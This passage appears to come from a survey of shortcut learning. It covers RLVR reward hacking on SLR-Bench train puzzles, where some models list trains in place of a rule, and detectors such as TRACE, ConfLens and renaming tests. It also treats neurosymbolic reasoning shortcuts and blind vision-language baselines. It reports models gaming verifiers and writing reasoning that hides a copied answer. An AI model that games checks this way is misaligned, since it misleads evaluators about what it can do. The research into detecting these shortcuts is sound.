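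Developers train many of these models by *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). The model writes several answers to a problem, a program called a *verifier* checks each one, and training makes the model more likely to produce the answers that passed. In mathematics, the verifier usually compares the final answer with a reference answer. In programming, it runs the model's code on tests. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that many people assumed such rewards were hard to exploit.

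A common version of the method compares each answer with the others that the model wrote for the same problem. If r_i is 1 for an answer that passes and 0 for one that fails, the training signal for answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group),

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a hard problem, and the only one that passes does so through a gap in the verifier. That answer gets a signal of about 2.6 and the others about −0.4. If a second answer passed because it solved the problem, both would get about 1.7. The verifier gave them the same reward, so training reinforces them equally.

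If evaluators score the finished model with the same verifier, the test has the same gap. New problems don't help, because an answer that exploits the gap can work on those too. This can happen even with a carefully built benchmark such as SLR-Bench, which the audit used. Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *SLR*, generated its 19,000 logic tasks by program and made sure the training and test tasks shared no rules, so a model cannot pass by memorising rules. But in their design, the same program supplies both the training rewards and the evaluation scores.

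### The train example

In each task, the model reads a description of some trains and their cars and learns which trains go east and which go west. It must then state the shortest rule that picks out the eastbound trains. In the simplest case there are two trains:

- train0 has a red car and goes east.
- train1 has a blue car and goes west.

The intended answer is a rule, "a train goes east if it has a red car", which the model writes in Prolog, a logic programming language. The shortcut is to list each train's direction, as in "train0 goes east, train1 goes west".

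A verifier that checks only the labels runs the answer as a program and tests whether the program derives "eastbound" for every eastbound train and for no westbound one. It treats anything the program cannot derive as false. Both answers pass this test. The cue is the train's name, which determines the label for these two trains but is useless for any other.

Helff, Delfosse and their co-authors introduced isomorphic perturbation testing, which repeats the check after renaming the objects. The trains and cars get new names (train0 becomes t1, train1 becomes t2), but the colours stay the same. The rule about red cars still classifies t1 as eastbound. The list refers to train0, which no longer exists, so it gives no direction for t1 and fails.

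A task T consists of background facts B, a set E⁺ of true statements that certain trains are eastbound, and a set E⁻ of false statements that the westbound trains are eastbound. An answer H solves T if B and H together entail every statement in E⁺ and none in E⁻. Let Φ be a one-to-one renaming of the objects that leaves their attributes unchanged, and let T^Φ be the renamed task. Then H is a shortcut if it solves T but not T^Φ.

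This is an invariance relation, but it applies to the verifier's verdict on a fixed answer. The model answers only once, because if testers asked it again with the renamed task, it could list the new names and pass again. Checking the same answer twice also removes the random variation between runs. Renaming never changes which rules are correct, so it produces none of the faulty edits that affected the text audits, and a correct rule cannot cause a false alarm.

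Some of the lists are hard to recognise by eye. In one task, GPT-5 wrote a rule saying that a train goes east if it contains car0_1 or any of several other named cars, up to car10_1. This has the form of a general rule but only identifies the example trains by their cars. Helff and colleagues take it as a sign that training may favour concealment. A simpler explanation is that the model may have been following the format in SLR-Bench's published prompt, which asks for a rule of the form "eastbound(Train) :- Body".

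Renaming does not expose a rule that relies on the wrong attributes. For instance, an answer could list full descriptions of every eastbound train, such as "one short red car with a railing, or two long blue cars". This list contains no names, so it would still pass after renaming. Similarly, a model can satisfy a logical constraint with concepts that its designers did not intend. Testers could catch such a list by generating new trains from the hidden rule and checking the answer on those.

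### How often models listed the trains

Each model answered 1,000 tasks across 20 levels of difficulty. Eight models that Helff and colleagues classed as trained without RLVR, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three sizes of Ministral, produced no shortcuts. GPT-5-mini produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort and 84 at high effort (83 in the paper's table).

Together, the models produced 40 shortcuts in levels 1 to 10 and 458 in levels 11 to 20. GPT-5 Nano accounts for 368 of these, but the other models show the same pattern, with four shortcuts in the lower half and 128 in the upper half, according to the paper's table. Helff and colleagues suggest that models fall back on listing the answers when finding the rule becomes too hard.

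The effect on a benchmark score can be large. The first two columns of figures below come from AIML-TUDA's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, which the same research group maintains. Their sum is the score each model would get from a verifier that checked only the labels.

| Model | Correct rules | Shortcuts | Score on labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 79.5% | 8.3% | 87.8% |
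| GPT-5 Nano, medium effort | 47.0% | 36.8% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 81.8% | 0.4% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o | 32.2% | 0% | 32.2% |

If the models were scored only on their labels, GPT-5 Nano would rank above GPT-5, although it finds the rule far less often. On the hardest quarter of the tasks, GPT-5 Nano would score about 77% instead of 3%.

#### Two training runs that differed in the verifier

Comparing finished models cannot show that RLVR caused the shortcuts, because the models differ in many other ways. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO, an open model, on SLR-Bench for about 500 steps each. The first copy got its reward from the label check and the second from the check with renamed objects. Everything else was the same, and the researchers recorded both rewards throughout.

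In the first run, the reward for matching the labels and the reward under renaming rose together until about step 250. After that, the label reward kept rising while the renaming reward levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale with a maximum of 10. Someone who saw only the label reward would have taken this for steady progress. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero.

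This is good evidence that a gap in the verifier can lead a model to list the answers instead of finding the rule. But the experiment had only one run per verifier, and D'Amour and colleagues found that retraining with another random seed can change which cues a model uses. The model had seven billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

#### Why many models show no shortcuts

RLVR does not always have this effect. OLMo-3 7B and OLMo-3 32B were trained with RLVR and gave no shortcuts, while OLMo-3.1 32B, which had more RLVR training, gave 13. Helff and colleagues had to assume how OpenAI trained the closed GPT models, so the contrast between models with and without RLVR depends partly on that assumption.

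The leaderboard weakens the contrast further. In July 2026 it had 56 entries, some for the same model at different effort settings, and 30 showed no shortcuts. Gemini 3 Flash, a reasoning model that found the correct rule in 80.8% of tasks, was one of these 30. OpenAI's models, including its open GPT-OSS models, produced 1,111 of the 1,143 shortcuts on the list. This suggests that something particular to their training matters, perhaps the kind of verifier, but there isn't enough public information to tell.

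Shortcuts increased steadily with reasoning effort in GPT-5-mini, but not in GPT-5 Nano or GPT-OSS 120B. GPT-5 Nano gave 70 shortcuts at low effort, 368 at medium and 325 at high, while GPT-OSS 120B gave 4, 57 and 11 at the same levels.

According to Gupta and Joshi, some gaps in a verifier do harm and others don't because a model can learn to exploit a gap only if it already sometimes produces an answer that does so, and if that answer earns more reward than a real attempt at the problem. They cite an experiment by Egashira and colleagues on arithmetic problems, in which the verifier also accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python". Training with this verifier left the share of correct answers at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% in a clean run. When a gap worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. In another study they cite, incomplete tests for programming tasks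 raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out tests by only 0.20 points, and the share of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 steps.

By this account, models should list answers most often on hard tasks, where attempts to find the rule are seldom rewarded. The results by level fit this prediction. But all of these results come from puzzles about trains, and Helff and colleagues leave open whether similar shortcuts occur in mathematical or causal reasoning.

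*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes metamorphic testing of the verifier itself, which can reveal the opposite error, where a verifier rejects correct answers. A program rewrites a correct answer in an equivalent form, such as "1/2" as "0.5", so any rejection must be a mistake. The renaming test found answers that the verifier should have rejected, and the SLR-Bench dataset now includes both checks, according to the tool's page, AIML-TUDA's *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT)*.

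### Detecting shortcuts from the reasoning

Other methods examine the chain of thought and don't require anyone to state a relation. The simplest is to have a second language model read it for signs of a shortcut. This often fails because the text can look sound even when the answer came from somewhere else. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that had learned to copy the answer from the problem's ID number. In one case, it worked plausibly through a counting problem until it made an error that led to exactly that number.

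#### Measuring reasoning effort

Wang and colleagues reasoned that a shortcut usually takes less work than the task. Their method, TRACE, measures how early in the reasoning a model could already have earned the reward:

1. Cut the chain of thought at several points between its beginning and its end.
2. At each point, add the markers that end the reasoning and open the answer, so that the model has to answer at once.
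3. For mathematics, sample five answers at each point and record the share that the verifier accepts. The verifier keeps whatever gap it had in training.
4. Plot these shares against the percentage of the reasoning that the model was allowed to use, and compute the area under the curve.

Suppose the cuts come at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%. A model that copies a leaked answer might have acceptance rates of 0.8, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which gives an area of about 0.98. A model that has to work the answer out might have rates of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1, which gives an area of about 0.28. TRACE flags an answer if its area exceeds the same model's average before reinforcement learning.

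To test the method, Wang and colleagues planted loopholes in mathematics and programming tasks. Some loopholes put the answer in the prompt; in the mathematics tasks, it was disguised as the problem's ID. Others were in the verifier, which accepted any negative number in mathematics and any program containing the word "else". They trained small models until the models exploited these loopholes.

The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged answers that are shortcuts with the share of shortcuts that are flagged. A perfect score is 1. For a three-billion-parameter model trained on leaked answers, TRACE scored close to 1.0 in mathematics, while a 72-billion-parameter language model that read the reasoning levelled off near 0.7. In programming, TRACE scored about 0.6, and a 32-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning scored less than 0.1.

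TRACE can also help find a loophole that nobody suspected. In one experiment, about a quarter of the training problems contained the leaked ID. Wang and colleagues sorted the model's answers into two clusters by their TRACE scores and asked a language model how the clusters differed. The language model correctly identified the ID, but it could not when they clustered the answers by the verdicts of the model that read the reasoning.

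#### Measuring early commitment

TRACE needs the faulty verifier to score the early answers. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, removed that requirement by measuring how firmly the model has settled on an answer, whether or not the answer would pass. Their method, ConfLens, also forces an answer after each step of the reasoning. It then looks at the probabilities that the model assigns to the next token, the first piece of text in the answer. If p_i is the probability of the i-th possible token, the confidence is

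C = Σ p_i log p_i.

The confidence C is the negative of the entropy. It is 0 when one token has all the probability and falls as the probability spreads out. With two tokens at 0.99 and 0.01, C is about −0.06, and with two at 0.5 each it is about −0.69. The final score is again an area, this time under the curve of C over the course of the reasoning. A large area means the model became confident early.

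Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on three small models. They used a prompt in which "a Stanford professor" suggests an answer, a prompt that leaks the answer without comment, and a faulty verifier, which in mathematics accepted any number divisible by five. The F1 scores for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct were as follows:

| Task and loophole | GPT-4o reading the reasoning | TRACE | ConfLens |
|---|---|---|---|
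| Mathematics, professor's hint | 0.641 | 0.658 | 0.732 |
| Mathematics, leaked answer | 0.622 | 0.902 | 0.904 |
| Mathematics, faulty verifier | 0.602 | 0.908 | 0.906 |
| Programming, professor's hint | 0.627 | 0.626 | 0.633 |
| Programming, leaked answer | 0.384 | 0.658 | 0.748 |
| Programming, faulty verifier | 0.522 | 0.738 | 0.796 |

ConfLens detects shortcuts about as well as TRACE in mathematics and somewhat better in programming. It is also much faster, at 0.35 seconds per mathematics problem compared with 3.82 for TRACE, because it doesn't sample several answers at every step. The scores for the professor's hint are less impressive than they look, because a method that flagged every answer would score 0.67 if half of the answers were shortcuts.

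#### What the two methods assume

A model can also commit to an answer early without using a shortcut. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that on easy questions, which mainly require recall, models settle on their final answer almost from the start and then write out reasoning they don't need. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) finds that commitment usually follows a single pivotal step, and that cutting up to 55% of the reasoning reduces accuracy only slightly. A large area therefore suggests a shortcut only if it is larger than the area for answers reached without one on problems of similar difficulty.

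TRACE sets its threshold from the model's scores before reinforcement learning, assuming that the model uses no shortcuts at that point. If it already does, the threshold is too high and TRACE misses cases. Reinforcement learning may also lengthen a model's reasoning in general, which would raise the scores of answers that use no shortcut. In their comparison, Zhang and colleagues instead chose the thresholds for both methods using validation data with known shortcuts, which a developer facing an unknown loophole would not have.

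Both methods cut the model's reasoning, so they can't test a model that produces none. One of Wang and colleagues' smallest models learned to skip reasoning when the verifier accepted "else", so they had to leave that model out of the test. ConfLens also needs the model's token probabilities. Neither method would be practical for an outsider testing a closed model that reveals only its final answers, but the renaming test works there.

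The experiments also depended on relations to identify which answers were shortcuts. Wang and colleagues replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one and checked whether the model then failed. For the faulty verifiers, they checked the same answers with a correct verifier. They could measure how well a method without relations worked only because they had planted the loopholes and could state what should happen without them.

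#### Shortcuts that only one kind of test can catch

Renaming fails to detect a shortcut that produces a correct answer. If the prompt of a train puzzle leaked the rule about red cars and the model copied it, the answer would still be correct after any renaming. TRACE could flag it, because the model could have given the rule before doing any reasoning. Its clusters might then help a developer find the leak, even if nobody had thought to test for one. ConfLens could flag the same answer without a verifier, so it can be used on questions that no program can check. It could also catch a model that simply adopts a professor's suggestion, a case where there may be no objects to rename.

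The opposite case is a model that searches for a rule for a long time, fails, and only then lists the trains. Its confidence could rise as late as that of a model that finds the rule, so TRACE and ConfLens might both miss the list, while renaming would expose it at once. Helff and colleagues found that shortcuts were concentrated among answers with long reasoning, which is consistent with this case, but a model could also plan to list from the start and write the rest for show. Wang's and Zhang's teams tested only mathematics and programming, so it is unknown whether their methods would detect the lists.

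## Logical constraints that a model can satisfy for the wrong reason

The renaming test for train puzzles needs a verifier that can check which trains go east. For many questions nobody knows the right answer, but a model's answers can still contradict each other. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. At least one forecast is wrong, because a team can't win the tournament without getting through the group stage.

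If a model violates a logical constraint, that proves it has made an error, even when nobody knows the correct answer. Satisfying the constraint proves much less, because a model can often do so without having learned what the constraint was meant to test.

### Contradictions as proof of an error

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used metamorphic testing to look for such contradictions in models whose answers people cannot grade. The size of a contradiction also sets a minimum for the error. If a model gives both an event and its opposite a 60% chance, the total is 20 points too high, so at least one forecast is at least 10 points too high.

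They first tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than any human. It rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). When a position has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change the game, so the rating should stay the same. In 200,000 random positions of this kind, the ratings differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Searching eight times as many positions before each rating reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

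Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to forecast events. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 80% or more than 120% in 10.9% of 175 pairs. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the figure was 52.6%. Randomness in the answers explained only a small part of the contradictions. Asking GPT-4 the same question four times produced less than a fifth as many large differences as rewording it.

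The third task was to decide whether a suspect should get bail. The researchers took the records of 1,560 real suspects and changed the number or seriousness of the crimes. In 78 cases (5%), GPT-3.5-turbo refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse version. This breaks the directional relation that a worse record must not improve a suspect's chances. The language models date from 2023, so these rates don't describe current models.

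None of these failures shows which cue caused it. The bail decisions might depend on a particular word in the record, or the model might be unstable on borderline cases. Leela became more consistent with more search, so some of its contradictions probably came from too little search. A contradiction also proves an error only if the relation really holds, and in the text audits a careless paraphrase can break it.

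A useless model can easily pass these checks. For example, a forecaster that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question never contradicts itself when a question is reversed or paraphrased. A model can also improve on one check while getting worse on another. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question before answering, its failures on opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its failures on paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

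The result of a test also depends on which inputs are changed. A model that predicted human rights violations from court cases rarely changed its decision when the researchers reworded a random fact. When they reworded the fact the model weighted most heavily, it reversed half of its "no violation" decisions.

### Correct answers from wrong concepts

Some developers build the constraints into the model. A *neurosymbolic* model combines a neural network that recognises concepts in the input, such as the digits in two pictures, with fixed logical rules that derive the answer from them, such as their sum. Developers usually have labels only for the final answers, so the network has to learn the concepts without labels for them. The rules ensure that the answer follows from the network's concepts, whether or not its "3" means a picture of a 3.

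The smallest example uses two pictures, each showing a 0 or a 1. The label is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are the same, a function that logicians call XOR. The network reads the pictures one at a time, and the rule compares the two readings. Suppose the network reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0:

| True digits | Correct label | Network's reading | Label from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
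| 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a *reasoning shortcut* as a set of learned concepts that fits the training labels as well as possible but does not match the true concepts. For example, a network can misread every digit and still get every label right.

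The swapped network's shortcut differs from that of a classifier that recognises cows by the grass. That classifier fails on a cow on sand, so new pictures can expose its shortcut. The swapped network gives the right answer for every possible pair of 0s and 1s, so testing it on more pairs cannot reveal the error, however balanced they are. The error shows only when someone inspects the concepts or reuses them. If the rule added the digits instead, for example, the network would give 0 + 0 = 2, because it reads each 0 as a 1.

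Marconato and colleagues illustrate the danger with a self-driving car that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights always stops at the right time. If the same network controls an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on when there are people on the road.

#### When reasoning shortcuts exist

Write g for the true concepts in an input, α(g) for the concepts that the network reports, and β for the rule that turns concepts into a label. The network gets every training label right if

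β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data.

Marconato and colleagues count the maps α that satisfy this condition. One of them is the correct map, and all the others are shortcuts. The count covers only networks that treat all pictures of the same digits alike. It depends on four things, which the XOR example illustrates:

- *The rules.* XOR gives the same result when both digits are swapped, so it cannot distinguish the correct reading from the swapped one.
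- *The training data.* The network could read the two digits correctly, swap them, call both 0 or call both 1. The full data exclude the last two options. If the data contained only pairs of equal digits, all four would fit.
- *The training objective.* Developers can reward the network for more than correct labels.
- *The network's design.* A network that read both pictures together could choose between two suitable readings for each of the four pairs. Then 2⁴ = 16 maps would fit instead of two.

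Collecting more data of the same kind changes none of these. In their experiments, reasoning shortcuts arose even with large, unbiased datasets.

### Counting the assignments that remain

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats the search for shortcuts as a constraint satisfaction problem, in which the task is to find every assignment of values that obeys the rules. If only the intended assignment does, there is no shortcut.

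Their main example has pictures of the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The training data contain only two kinds of pair, 0 with 3 and 1 with 2, and in both cases the label is the sum, 3. If φ(d) is the network's reading of pictures of the digit d, the constraints are

φ(0) + φ(3) = 3 and φ(1) + φ(2) = 3.

They also assume that the network uses each reading for exactly one digit. Then φ(0) can be any of the four digits, which determines φ(3). Two digits are left for φ(1), and φ(2) gets the last one, so there are 4 × 2 = 8 assignments. Listing the readings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 in order, they are 0123 (the intended one), 0213, 1032, 1302, 2031, 2301, 3120 and 3210. A network with a perfect score on this task could have learned any of the eight.

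The seven shortcuts come from *symmetries*, changes to the readings that leave every constraint true. Swapping 0 and 3 does not change their sum, and neither does swapping 1 and 2. No constraint links the two pairs, so the network can make neither swap, either one, or both, which gives four assignments, including the correct one. Exchanging one pair for the other gives four more.

Trying every swap of two readings can miss shortcuts. Takemura and colleagues give an example with three digits, where each must be one more than the one before and 0 follows 2. Swapping any two readings breaks a constraint, but rotating all three gives 120 or 201, which satisfy every constraint.

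#### Results by domain

They therefore wrote a program to list every assignment that satisfies the constraints, and ran it on eight tasks from RSBench, a collection of tests for reasoning shortcuts. A second program then removed the shortcuts by fixing the network's reading of one concept at a time.

| Task | Concepts | Shortcuts | Shortcuts if each reading is used once | Readings fixed to remove all shortcuts |
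|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Kandinsky (abstract figures) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 3,455 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR (pairs of objects) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 5,759 | failed |
| BDD-OIA (driving scenes) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | 21 |
| SDD-OIA (driving scenes) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | failed |

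The digit tasks need little repair. For Kandinsky and BDD-OIA, the program had to fix every concept, which amounts to giving the network the complete answer. The program's failures on CLE4EVR and SDD-OIA are puzzling. By its own definition, fixing all the concepts leaves only one assignment, so it should have succeeded within eight and 21 steps, respectively. Perhaps the researchers encoded these tasks differently from the definition.

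The program stopped counting at 10,000, so the real numbers for the constraints that reached this limit may be much higher. But Takemura and colleagues derived the constraints for the last four tasks from only two to eight made-up examples. The full training data would add constraints and might exclude many of the shortcuts. For Kandinsky, they also cut the number of concepts from 18 to eight.

Counting took less than a second per task. However, they proved that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete in general, so no known method is fast for all large cases. The count also gives only the number of wrong assignments that could pass for a task, not which one a particular network will learn.

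### Rules whose condition never holds

A rule of the form "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, so a model can satisfy it by making P false. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, demonstrated this with handwritten digits. They removed the labels from all the 6s in the training data and instead gave the network the rule that if a picture turned upside down is a 9, the original is a 6. A network can satisfy this rule by learning to recognise 6s, or by never classifying an upside-down picture as a 9.

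They compared their training method with others that turn a rule into a penalty during training, including semantic loss and DL2. The first three columns of numbers are their results on test pictures of 6s, and the last column is derived from them.

| Method | Rule satisfied | Upside-down picture not called 9 | Original called 6 | Rule broken when the upside-down picture is called 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
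| Semantic loss | 97.0% | 97.0% | 0% | 100% |
| DL2 | 91.3% | 91.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 98.9% | 49.7% | 97.7% | about 2% |

The model trained with semantic loss recognised no 6s, although its result in the first column is nearly as good as the new method's. The rule's condition held on only 3% of the pictures, and the model broke the rule on all of them. An audit of an "if" rule therefore needs to report both how often the condition holds and how often the model breaks the rule in those cases, because a model for which the condition never holds will have a violation rate of zero whatever it has learned.

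Li and colleagues tried to prevent empty satisfaction by giving each part of the rule a weight that training adjusts. The weights are meant to track whether the rule holds because the upside-down picture is not a 9 or because the original is a 6. But when Takemura and Inoue ran this method for comparison in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026), it recognised 0% of the 6s. They trained it with five passes through 10,000 examples, and differences in training may explain the gap from Li and colleagues' results, but either way the method doesn't work reliably.

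In the same comparison, semantic loss and the neurosymbolic systems DeepProbLog and NeurASP also recognised no 6s, although they avoided calling 94% to 100% of the upside-down pictures 9. DeepStochLog, another neurosymbolic system, recognised 97.7% of the 6s, and Takemura and Inoue's own method, MatLP, recognised 92.3%. When Takemura and Inoue hid the 9s instead and reversed the rule, MatLP recognised only 65.6% of the 9s.

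Checking whether the condition occurs takes little work. An auditor collects some pictures on which it should hold, such as a few dozen that a person has identified as 6s, turns them upside down, and counts how often the model calls them 9. This detects empty satisfaction but doesn't teach the model what a 6 looks like.

### What it costs to exclude the wrong concepts

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews the remedies for reasoning shortcuts and concludes that finding effective ones that don't require significant labelling remains an open problem. The most direct remedy is to label some of the concepts, which in theory can take very few labels. For XOR, one picture labelled "0" is enough because it rules out the swapped reading. In the example with four digits, labelling a picture of a 1 as "1" leaves only two assignments, 0123 and 3120.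 (Takemura and colleagues mention four remaining assignments in their introduction, but their worked example confirms that there are two.) A label for a 0 or a 3 then rules out 3120.

If each label has r possible values, telling N assignments apart takes at least log_r N labels. Here there are eight assignments and four possible values, so the bound is log₄ 8 = 1.5 and at least two labels are necessary. In the worst case, a developer has to label every concept on which the remaining assignments disagree.

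These numbers hold only if one labelled picture determines how the network reads every picture of that digit. A real network could memorise the labelled picture and still misread the others, so it needs many labelled examples of each concept. For a driving model with 21 concepts, someone would have to label those concepts in many scenes.

Training can also reward the network for concepts from which a second network can reconstruct the original pictures. This requires no labels and rules out maps that give different combinations of digits the same reading. It does not help with XOR, because the swapped digits contain as much information as the correct ones.

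Another remedy is to train the network on a second task that uses the same concepts but breaks the symmetry. If the XOR network also has to predict the sum of the digits, it must read 0s correctly, because only 0 + 0 gives 0. This remedy requires a suitable second task and labelled data for it.

Takemura and Inoue tested a version of this on MNIST-Half, whose training data contain only four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two determine how the network must read 0 and 1. The other two also hold if it reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3. Adding the sum 0 + 2 = 2 leaves only the correct assignment. They measured how often each system read single digits correctly:

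| System | Four sums | With 0 + 2 = 2 | With 0 + 3 = 3 and 0 + 4 = 4 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatLP | 41.1% | 68.3% | 99.5% |
| NeurASP, with each digit pair written out | 41.1% | 97.4% | 99.3% |
| NeurASP, original form | 41.0% | 41.1% | 99.5% |
| Semantic loss | 19.1% | 19.1% | 27.1% |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

About 41% of the test pictures of these five digits show a 0 or a 1, so a network would score about 41% if it read 0 and 1 correctly and every 2, 3 and 4 wrongly, as the shortcuts would cause it to do. The extra sum excludes all the shortcuts in both forms of NeurASP, but it affected the two forms very differently.

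Shortcuts cannot explain scores below 41%, although Takemura and Inoue attribute the other systems' low scores to shortcuts as well. Any network that satisfies the first two sums classifies 0 and 1 correctly, so DeepProbLog and semantic loss had not learned to satisfy even the original constraints. Excluding every wrong assignment is therefore not enough to make a network learn the right one, and developers still have to test its concepts on labelled pictures.

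## Vision-language benchmarks that can be answered without the image

A partial-input test measures how well a model can predict the answers when part of the input is hidden. It does not require a stated relation, labels for the model's concepts, or a cue named in advance, but someone has to judge which part of the input should not be enough on its own to predict the answers.

### Hypothesis-only baselines

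Two papers from 2018 found that in natural language inference, the hypothesis alone often reveals a lot about the label, though it should reveal very little without the premise. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) reports that fastText, a simple classifier that uses only single words and pairs of neighbouring words, performed well without the premise. The paper traces this to the habits of the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote the contradiction "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks", in which "not" hints at the label. For neutral hypotheses, workers often added a purpose, such as selling the sticks to provide for her family.

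*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) extended the test to ten datasets. On six of them, a classifier that saw only the hypothesis did significantly better than always choosing the most common label. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) tested hypothesis-only classifiers on SNLI, which contains the bamboo example. A simple word-count model reached 64% accuracy and BERT reached 72%, while guessing among the three labels would give about 33%. Hypotheses written by language models also contained cues to the label. Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses did better on those of other language models than on SNLI, so different models may produce similar cues.

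### Training on the test set

A vision-language model takes text together with pictures or video and answers in text. The corresponding partial-input test removes the pictures, and researchers call it a *blind* test. Usually they prompt a ready-made model with the questions alone. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should “Train on the Test Set”*, argue that this misses many cues, and propose the Test-set Stress-Test:

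1. Remove the pictures from the benchmark and keep the questions and answer options.
2. Divide the questions into five groups.
3. Train a language model on four groups, including the correct answers, and have it answer the fifth.
4. Repeat this until every group has had its turn, so that no model answers a question it saw in training.

The overall accuracy estimates how much of the benchmark a model could solve from text alone. Each question x also gets a bias score s(x), the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. If s(x) is close to 1, the model could predict the answer from patterns it learned in the other questions.

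Brown and colleagues used the language model Qwen2.5-7B. On two benchmarks, they also trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees, on features that they chose by hand. The table gives accuracies in per cent, all without pictures:

| Benchmark | Most common answer | Qwen, prompted only | Qwen, trained | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench (objects in images) | 43.1 | 40.1 | 73.4 | 75.5 |
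| VSI-Bench (rooms on video) | 34.0 | 25.0 | 56.4 | 43.5 |
| MMMU (college subjects) | – | 34.9 | 43.5 | – |
| VideoMME (general video) | – | 35.3 | 41.7 | – |

On CV-Bench and VSI-Bench, the prompted model did worse than a rule that always gives the most common answer. Its low scores don't rule out shortcuts in the text, because some patterns are visible only across many questions. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have an answer of three or less, and "keyboard" is always correct when it appears in CV-Bench's depth questions. The prompted model had no access to these patterns, but a model can learn them from training data made in the same way.

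Brown and colleagues generated 10,000 new questions by VSI-Bench's procedure and trained a vision-language model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on them. Its accuracy rose by 20.4 points with video and by 18.8 points without it. Most of the apparent progress in spatial vision could therefore be achieved without the video, although part of it may have come from learning the format and usual range of the answers.

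Training on separate data can fail to reveal patterns specific to the test set. For example, one type of VSI-Bench question asks for the order in which objects appear in a video, and "clock" is in fourth place in all 50 correct answers that include it. The method therefore trains on the test questions themselves.

The random forest finds fewer cues on VSI-Bench than the language model does, but it shows which features it used. On questions about object size, it scored 61.4% and relied almost entirely on the average size of that kind of object. Dishwashers in the data average 90 cm, with a standard deviation of only 3 cm, so "90 cm" is nearly always a good answer. Brown and colleagues count using this knowledge as a shortcut, even though it is accurate, because it makes the video unnecessary in a test of vision.

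#### Removing the predictable questions

The bias scores also tell a benchmark's designers which questions to drop. Brown and colleagues removed a small batch of the most predictable questions from VSI-Bench, recomputed the scores for the rest, and repeated the process. The recomputation matters because removing one pattern can strengthen another. They dropped 937 of 3,056 questions, using the scores from the random forest, and then tested LLaVA-Video-7B again:

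| LLaVA-Video-7B | With video | Blind | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions, no extra training | 36.7% | 25.9% | 10.8 |
| Pruned questions, no extra training | 31.3% | 20.3% | 11.0 |
| Original questions, after extra training | 57.1% | 44.7% | 12.4 |
| Pruned questions, after extra training | 48.7% | 32.0% | 16.6 |

Pruning hardly changed the gap between accuracy with video and blind accuracy for the model without extra training, but it widened the gap by about a third for the trained model, so the pruned benchmark is better at distinguishing use of the video from guessing. However, the extra training still raised blind accuracy on the pruned questions by 11.7 points, two thirds as much as it raised accuracy with video. Many cues evidently remain, perhaps including some that the language model could detect and the random forest could not.

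### Diagnoses of images that nobody supplied

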